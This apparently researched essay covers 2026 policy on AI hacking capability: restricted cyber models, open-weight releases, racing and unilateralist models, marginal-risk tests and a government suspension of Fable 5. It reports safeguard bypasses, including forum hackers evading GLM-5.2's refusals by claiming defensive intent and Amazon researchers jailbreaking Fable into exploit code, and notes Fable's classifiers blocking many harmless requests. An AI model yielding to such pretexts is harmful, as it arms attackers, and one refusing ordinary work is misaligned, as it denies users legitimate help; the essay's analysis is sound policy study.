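The best evidence that the head start worked would be that attacks did less damage after the capability spread than they otherwise would have. So far there is little such evidence. Attackers were already using AI before there was an open-weight equivalent of Mythos. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, an article on Glasswing's first month, mentions that Google had confirmed the first real attack to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. That was about three months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

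In September, Fasano and colleagues judged, based on simulated tests, that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors. The complex attacks by GLM-5.3 that The Straits Times reported in October also took place in controlled simulations. OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models, but its figures cover only its own closed models, not GLM-5.3.

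VulnCheck checked whether attackers use the flaws Anthropic finds. By 9 November, it had identified 442 entries in the CVE register that credit Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. It found that attackers had exploited two of these flaws. One was in the publishing software Ghost and let a stranger read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck's Garrity concludes that the danger Anthropic described isn't materialising.

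Two in 442 is low, but there is more than one possible explanation. Attackers may have had no use for most of these flaws, or users may have installed the fixes before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. To tell which, somebody would have to compare this rate with the rate for similar flaws found by other means. The register also omits many flaws that partners found in their own products and fixed quietly. And the two attacks don't show whether attackers used AI, since they could have exploited either flaw without a model's help.

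By mid-November, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about eleven weeks, and some of the attacks it made possible may still be undiscovered. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its servers, but no provider is monitoring a gang that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects the damage to come from private AI agents that could help criminals with many tasks at once, as they break into a network, stay there and spread to other machines. He argues that most cybercriminals aren't held up by any single task, such as finding a new flaw. If he is right, much of the new crime will rely on stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Glasswing's fixes would do little to prevent it, and improving backups and login checks would have been a better use of the head start.

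### What the restriction itself added

The head start's most certain achievement is the repair of software flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker run a perfect imitation of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the flaw before anyone could download a comparable model, so attackers who have GLM-5.3 today can't use it against updated devices.

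Those repairs came from using the model, which Anthropic could have done while also selling it to everyone. The restriction kept attackers from using Mythos Preview during the repairs, but it also kept out defenders who were not on the list, some of whom would have found and fixed flaws themselves. To work out the net effect, we would need to know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have found and used between April and August if they had been able to buy access. Others fixed 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, which shows that different people do find the same bugs, but not how often criminals would have been among them.

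Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April. The nearest substitute would be to compare the number of successful attacks on software from organisations that joined Glasswing at the start with the number on software from similar organisations that joined in June or never did. Nobody has published the data for this comparison, and it would be rough because Anthropic chose its first partners for the importance of their software, which also makes them attractive targets.

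Anthropic's ledger may eventually help answer part of the question. For each finding in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a code computed from the finding's details, before it reveals the finding itself. When attackers exploit a flaw and Anthropic releases the details, outsiders can verify that Anthropic already knew about the flaw, and since when. If many attacks use flaws that had been in the ledger for months, defenders will have wasted much of their head start between discovery and repair. So far, though, the ledger covers only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings.

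## Does competition defeat a careful developer?

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, but it could not control when Z.ai would publish a similar model. Two theoretical arguments imply that careful developers will often face this problem. In one, rivals neglect safety because each wants to finish first. In the other, every developer means well, but the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

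### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

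A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team's capability ranges from 0 to a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than losing, since a rival's system would have been just as likely to work but would have been worth less to it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is an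 extra chance ε of disaster, which the team causes only if it wins. With n equal teams, it wins 1/n of the time, so the cost is ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Either way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25 percent chance of disaster. Five teams settle on 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance. A team gains the same amount from lowering its safety slightly in either race, but in the larger race it is less likely to win and therefore less likely to cause a disaster.

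Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs to be only just fast enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by taking more risks to overtake it. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for μ = 1.5:

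| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

In every column, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Lower enmity between teams always makes it safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

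The model describes misuse imperfectly, because only the winner's system can cause harm in it. A hacking tool can do damage even if its developer lost the race, so a careful winner doesn't protect anyone from a careless competitor. But a developer can restrict who uses an AI system without slowing its research. Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview in April, yet in September *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the AI race and noted that it had just had two consecutive profitable quarters.

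### When the most optimistic developer decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes situations in which several unselfish people or organisations can each take an action that affects everyone, and each will take it only if it believes the action would do more good than harm. One example is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s, and which each kept secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than the publication would.

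If each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a release acceptable, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 10 percent, that chance is 10 percent for one developer, 41 percent for five, 65 percent for ten and 88 percent for twenty. So a capability can become public even when nine out of ten developers are expected to withhold it.

This can happen even if the developers' estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues assume that each developer's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each developer has about a 16 percent chance of thinking the value is positive. With four developers, the chance that at least one thinks so is about half, and one is enough for the release to happen.

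Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers share their evidence and reasoning, although this can be dangerous when the evidence would help an attacker. Developers can also discount their own optimism by asking, before they release a model, what they would believe if they learned that everyone else had decided against release. In one worked example, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the value to be above zero, but if four people could each act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least about 1. When disagreement persists, developers can defer to a group's decision or a law, even if they still think it is wrong.

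*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support such conformity. The arithmetic also favours useful releases. If publishing a model would do more good than harm, but each of ten developers has only a 10 percent chance of realising this, there is a 65 percent chance that the public gets it. Whether a lone release is a mistake or a correction depends on its effects, which the formula does not measure.

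### What changes when developers watch each other

The 65 percent figure depends on the ten judgements being independent, but developers read each other's safety reports, and the same government institutes test several companies' models. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance of a release would be 10 percent. If they agreed completely half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38 percent. But when developers reach the same verdict, they can also all make the same mistake and release the model.

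One company's release can also change what other developers decide. Once a dangerous model has been published, releasing a similar one adds less risk, so companies that had decided against release may reconsider. A company's decision to restrict its model can encourage rivals to do the same, because it may be evidence that the danger is real and because they will lose fewer customers by restricting their own.

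The formula also treats every release alike, even though developers can withdraw hosted access but not published weights. Whether control is lost for good depends on how many capable developers are willing to publish weights, and there are far fewer of them than companies that sell AI.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the extra safeguards the company must introduce as its models reach particular levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise, so it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race behaves much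 the same way when everyone's capability is known, taking only as many precautions as its lead allows.

OpenAI's 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

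Such clauses follow from marginal risk, but they also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If two companies have each promised to stay more protective than the other, neither can lower the other's standards, but a third company that has made no such promise can lower both.

Neither company's record in 2026 shows a collapse in standards. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after it weakened its promise. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities about a week after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, when it could have argued that a rival had changed the risks. These are weak tests of the clauses, though. GLM-5.3 was less capable than Astra in most published comparisons, so OpenAI had little basis to claim that a comparable model was already available. Anthropic's old promise concerned pausing development, and withholding a finished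 product is a smaller sacrifice because the company can go on training the next one.

### Z.ai's case for an open shield

Z.ai argued that restricting access endangers defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced cyber tools, rather than a few companies with closed models controlling them. Axios quotes its slogan that an open world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and claimed its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of high or critical severity.

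Hugging Face provided the best example for this argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. An organisation under attack can't wait for a company to approve its application, and it doesn't have to if it already has a model's weights. If even a well-known company had trouble getting help, an unpaid maintainer could expect no better. But a closed developer could also provide a model that helps with such investigations if it approved defenders in advance. Attackers can also download open weights without anyone's permission.

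Z.ai responded to the danger by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and planning to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing, so Anthropic's example probably had some influence on Z.ai.

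Z.ai copied mostly the procedure. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at Anthropic and OpenAI. Z.ai acknowledged that its control would end once the weights were public. The two weeks of limits made up only about a tenth of the 143 days between Anthropic's announcement and the release of the weights. Defenders had most of that time because Z.ai still had to build the model.

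In terms of the unilateralist's curse, Z.ai was the developer that judged release acceptable. Three days after GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He works for a competitor, and attacks since then have neither confirmed nor refuted his warning. If he is wrong, Z.ai's decision will look more like a useful correction.

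### Did rivals imitate Anthropic?

The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*, published within days of the Mythos announcement, cited an Axios report that OpenAI was also preparing a cyber model for a small group of companies. But it noted that OpenAI had already launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with $10 million in credits for defensive work. OpenAI therefore can't have got the idea of vetting cyber users from Project Glasswing.

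A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI implicitly criticised Anthropic's approach by writing that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But OpenAI later restricted access to Astra and GPT-6 Cyber too, and Google limited first access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model at the end of September. Several explanations fit this sequence, and they have different implications for how long the restrictions will last.

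Shared caution can explain much of why OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access. OpenAI tightened access most sharply after its own tests put Astra at the Critical level, and it might have done that even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. If so, companies will keep restricting models as long as their test results look alarming.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks example matters more. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible companies attract better staff and other companies copy them to compete. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. He gives no figures, and recruits have a reason to praise the values of the company that is hiring them. The blogger thezvi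 worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such praise could mislead other companies about what attracts staff. His larger objection is that a company has to stay near the front to set an example, which pushes others to race faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

Commercial advantage could produce the same restrictions. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public as Amodei called for a slower pace. A restricted model can attract attention and wealthy customers, and is harder for rivals to copy by collecting its answers. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because the companies also took steps that seem to have set them back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledges that its pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Straits Times'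 *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks and paused general releases. A company seeking only profit would probably have restricted access while continuing to train at full speed. However, both companies were leaders and could withstand some delay, and outsiders have only their word for how much it set them back.

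There is less evidence for legal and political pressure. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what its competitors did, so one firm's restrictions could make it legally riskier for another to have none. This could explain why a second company restricts a model, but not why the first one does. Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open-weight models. Z.ai was winning users among Western developers, so it had a reason to look responsible before any such rules arrived. This is only a plausible motive. Z.ai itself described its delay as a safety measure.

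### Proposals to slow down together

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 AI company employees, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Thinking Machines, warned that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman of Thinking Machines added that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge matters because a company that would slow down if others did has to know that the others feel the same way.

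*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating AI. They agreed on independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about how large a role the US government should have.

On 12 September, Amodei went further and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some coordination between companies would be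 legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He was mainly worried about losing control of AI systems, but slower progress would also delay the next hacking capability.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk's support was narrower. Outlook India reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would limit misuse for as long as every company kept its models secure, but the companies would still be racing to build them.

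Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given the newspaper some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to make sure that a slowdown did not let China overtake the United States.

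The companies renewed their appeals on 30 November. Amodei proposed a law that would require audits and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait. OpenAI called for shared safety standards and said it had to make its own decisions without knowing what standards its rivals would apply. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios column, notes that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. It also quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb the fixed costs while developers of many small models could not.

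The most concrete joint commitments by early December came from a voluntary accord that six companies had signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set on 3 December. Each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these measures limits how fast a company trains models or stops it from publishing weights.

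Outside auditors might still make a later agreement easier to trust. In the race model, danger increases when teams learn how capable their rivals are. But auditors could confirm that a rival was taking precautions without revealing how advanced its models were. They would need enough access to find violations. According to thezvi, the evaluators already inside the companies lack some of the access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

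Bostrom and colleagues describe another obstacle, which is that a single refusal can spoil an agreement that requires everyone to take part. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would again be 65 percent. An agreement among two or three leaders is easier to reach, but leaves out the companies most likely to publish comparable weights.

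### Why the followers matter

Attackers get a capability as soon as any developer releases it without effective limits. Suppose one company builds a dangerous model, its two closest rivals would sell similar models to anyone after one and two months, and a follower would publish the weights of another after five. If only the first company restricts access, defenders have a head start of one month. If all three leaders agree to do so, the head start is five months. Their agreement can't extend it further because the follower isn't part of it.

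An agreement to train more slowly can shorten the lag between the leaders and a follower. If the leaders delay their next model by three months and the follower stays on schedule, a five-month lag shrinks to two. The follower may also be delayed if it depends on the leaders' published methods or their models' answers. If everyone is delayed by three months, the lag stays at five months, but society has more time to prepare before the capability exists. The lag grows only if the follower loses more time than the leaders do.

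The same problem appears in the race model when everyone's capability is known. Two competing leaders each have very little room for precautions if they are only weeks apart, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in April. If they act as one team, they have more room because it depends on their lead over the best outsider. But they lose that room if outsiders catch up while they wait. By the estimates for 2026, open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed each new model by that full amount and the followers did not slow down, the lead would be gone within two to four model generations.

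This is why Amodei combines pacing with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. Those measures might slow the followers but can't stop them from training more efficiently or learning from published research. They also make it harder to persuade China to join. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline may help them respond to an attack, but it does not oblige Z.ai to keep the weights of its next model private.

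## What does restricted access cost, and who should decide?

A restriction in the United States may delay attackers by only a few months, because Z.ai can publish its next model's weights whatever American companies agree to do. If a comparable open-weight model arrives after five months, every defender outside the chosen group will also have spent those five months without the best tool.

### Who goes without

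Restricting access probably hurts small organisations most, because they have the fewest alternatives. A large bank can pay specialists to search its software for flaws, while a rural hospital may have nobody to do it. On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies published an open letter asking AI developers to give their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers. The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) lists Google and Anthropic among the signatories, so three leading developers were asking for something they could largely do themselves. The signatories also wanted governments to help coordinate and fund cyberdefence, which may matter more than model access to a hospital with no one to install software fixes.

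Customers of the public models face other drawbacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. This safety margin was wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this policy carries "real costs for us with customers".

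Restricted access also limits outside scrutiny. When Z.ai published GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and tested the model on its own servers, and two security companies published evaluations within about a week. To measure Mythos Preview's capabilities, CAISI needed a version with the outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary researchers cannot get. A university group without an invitation has to rely on what the developer and its chosen testers publish. Vanya Cohen made a related complaint in 2019, saying that withholding GPT-2 had slowed work on countermeasures.

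Restricted access can leave whole countries waiting. By mid-June, Anthropic had discussed sharing Mythos Preview with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet done so, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed an agreement on access only on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the model's announcement. India still benefits when an American partner repairs Linux, because Indian servers run it too, but American companies have little reason to check software written for Indian banks or ministries.

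### OpenAI's objection, and its own vetting

A developer that restricts a useful defensive tool gains power over its customers' safety. OpenAI raised this problem on 14 April 2026, when it objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves.

On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Individuals who wanted fewer refusals from its other models had to submit a photo of a government ID to the company Persona (Willison, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) stated that broad access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The company's action plan for the spring, described in TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, would extend the programme to federal, state and local government and to smaller infrastructure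 providers.

Objective criteria are fairer than a list of invited partners, but OpenAI writes them, applies them and can change them, so one company still decides who gets access. OpenAI also has a stake in the outcome because some applicants sell security scanners that compete with its own, Codex Security, which it says has helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has turned away an applicant for competing with it, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did, since applicants who fail verification cannot appeal or get an explanation.

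OpenAI has less power over a defender it rejects if that defender can get a capable model elsewhere. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* predicted in February that many providers would soon offer models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones. Z.ai uses the same point to argue for open tools. More alternatives reduce both the harm done by a wrongful rejection and the protection the restriction provides.

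### Measuring what one release adds

To decide whether a restriction is worth these drawbacks, a developer needs to know how much harm it would prevent. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without the new model, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model adds to the threat, estimates how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the assessment.

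In the case of GLM-5.2, the threat might be a criminal who wants to write attacks on known software flaws without getting caught. That criminal could already download DeepSeek V4 Pro before June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent of 285 difficult hacking challenges and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32 percent. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, but with its outer safeguards switched off. A criminal using the public version would have to get past those safeguards and avoid having the account closed.

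Existing defences include software updates, network monitoring and bans by the companies that host closed models. Such bans can't stop a criminal from running GLM-5.2 at home, and the model's built-in refusals were a weak substitute. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could bypass its limits, one of them just by saying that he wanted to protect his company.

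Defending against the extra skill GLM-5.2 could give attackers would mostly mean doing more of what organisations should already do. Installing an update stops attacks on the flaw it repairs, whichever model wrote them. Defenders could also use GLM-5.2 themselves, which the security company Graphistry recommended. The largest uncertainty is how many criminals could use the extra skill. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had found were still not very good.

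On this evidence, GLM-5.2 added modestly to what attackers could do with earlier open-weight models. It added more for attackers mainly worried about detection by a closed provider. A ban on GLM-5.2 alone would therefore have prevented little. Kapoor and colleagues' test does not set a limit on added risk, and like OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, it can allow a series of small increases that add up to a large one.

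The test also covers only the risks. Kapoor and colleagues argue separately that open models let more people decide what behaviour is acceptable, help research and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. When they applied their test to earlier studies of misuse, they concluded the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models in most areas.

### The case for withholding the most capable models

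In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) draw a different lesson from thin evidence. They accept that openness has done far more good than harm for most software and most AI so far. But they expect some future models to be capable of such extreme damage that publishing their weights would be a mistake, at least at first. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that waits for clear evidence of harm will get it too late to act on it.

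They also argue that a developer can provide many of the benefits of openness by other means. Researchers can study a model through a special interface that reveals more than the public one. Outside auditors can check it, and rewards for reporting faults can attract a wider group of testers. A company could share power by giving the public a say in its decisions, or share profit by distributing some of its earnings.

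Most of these substitutes depend on the company's continued goodwill. A company can withdraw a researcher's special access after they publish an embarrassing result, but it can't take back a model they have downloaded. Public participation would give people outside the company real power only if its decisions were binding on the company. Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to oversee decisions about the riskiest models, rather than leaving those decisions to developers.

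The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The first model to reach a dangerous ability has the highest marginal risk, because attackers have nothing like it, so Kapoor and colleagues' test would often support withholding it too. The papers differ on what to do when the evidence is missing. A developer can reasonably publish a model that makes slightly better spam and watch what happens. If experts think there is a small but real chance that a model would help kill thousands of people, the developer should have to produce good evidence that it is safe to publish.

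### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined the same choice for research findings in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer security researchers often argue that publishing a flaw makes people safer, because secrecy keeps defenders ignorant while attackers find the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same is true in their field.

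The effect of publication depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and can use it, and on whether defenders learn something new and can turn it into protection. Defenders need a fix that works and a way to get it to everyone at risk. They often have both for software flaws, because a company can write a repair once and send it to millions of machines. They don't have both for many harms from AI, because those harms exploit people's habits and institutions, which take years to change.

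The benefit of disclosing a flaw depends on how many owners install the fix. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 computers, and there is a 20 percent chance that attackers will discover it this year if nobody publishes it. Secrecy then leaves an average of 2,000 computers exposed (0.2 × 10,000). If the maintainer publishes the flaw with a repair, 1,000 computers remain exposed when 90 percent of owners install it, which is better than secrecy, but 5,000 remain exposed when only half do, which is worse. In this simplified case, disclosure helps when the share of computers left unrepaired is smaller than the chance that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

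Voice cloning has no comparable fix. A bank can stop accepting voices as passwords, but nobody can send pensioners an update that detects when a caller is imitating a grandson's voice. Publishing a better cloning method therefore helps defenders only a little, unless criminals would almost certainly have got it soon anyway.

Giving more defenders access to a model like Mythos Preview likewise helps if they can fix the flaws they find and get the fixes installed. By November, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported, so wider access might have mostly added to the backlog. A company with its own repair staff would have gained much more. The best candidates for early access are therefore those who can fix flaws and distribute the fixes, including small projects if somebody pays for the work.

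### A voluntary review

By the summer of 2026, the US government wanted a role in these decisions. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together.

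The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including frontier models where appropriate, and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. In principle, these measures addressed two of the problems with restricting access, the exclusion of small defenders and the shortage of help with fixes.

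PPC Land points out that the review closely resembled a Biden administration requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The new review depended on companies' consent, but ten days later the government showed that it could act without their consent.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and warned of criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The letter cited export laws on technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

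The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. It also warns businesses that their own software might be calling the models automatically.

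The government cited national security, fearing that hostile users could jailbreak the models, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had gotten Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) adds that a call from Amazon's chief executive and possible Chinese access to Mythos reportedly alarmed officials.

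Officials had some reason for alarm. Two months earlier, Anthropic had called a model of this class too dangerous for general release, and Fable was the same underlying model with filters added. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as, in effect, a cyber weapon. An official who had heard that warning could reasonably want to know how strong the filters were before hundreds of millions of people got access.

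Anthropic replied that the bypass revealed nothing special. Its later tests in effect checked marginal risk. Several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code, even its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. The company said that probably no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases.

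These tests are strong evidence about the output Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have produced with more effort. Officials could not have known the answer on the evening of 12 June. They could have asked for the comparison before ordering the shutdown, or kept asking while the model stayed online under closer monitoring. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the government may have thought persuasion had failed.

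### The security experts' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported 126 signatures, and the total soon rose to nearly 150. The signatories argued that the bypass allowed only the kind of code review that defenders do every day, and that the government should base restrictions on scientific evidence and a fair, transparent process. Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's findings and thought that other public models, some of them Chinese, also posed any risks it showed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and reached a similar view. She added that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

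Stamos feared that companies would respond by removing defensive skills from their models. He told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". He works for a company that sells AI security, and many of the other signatories also had a commercial interest in access to good models. But the judgement about the bypass did not depend only on what they said, since Anthropic named the models that could reproduce it.

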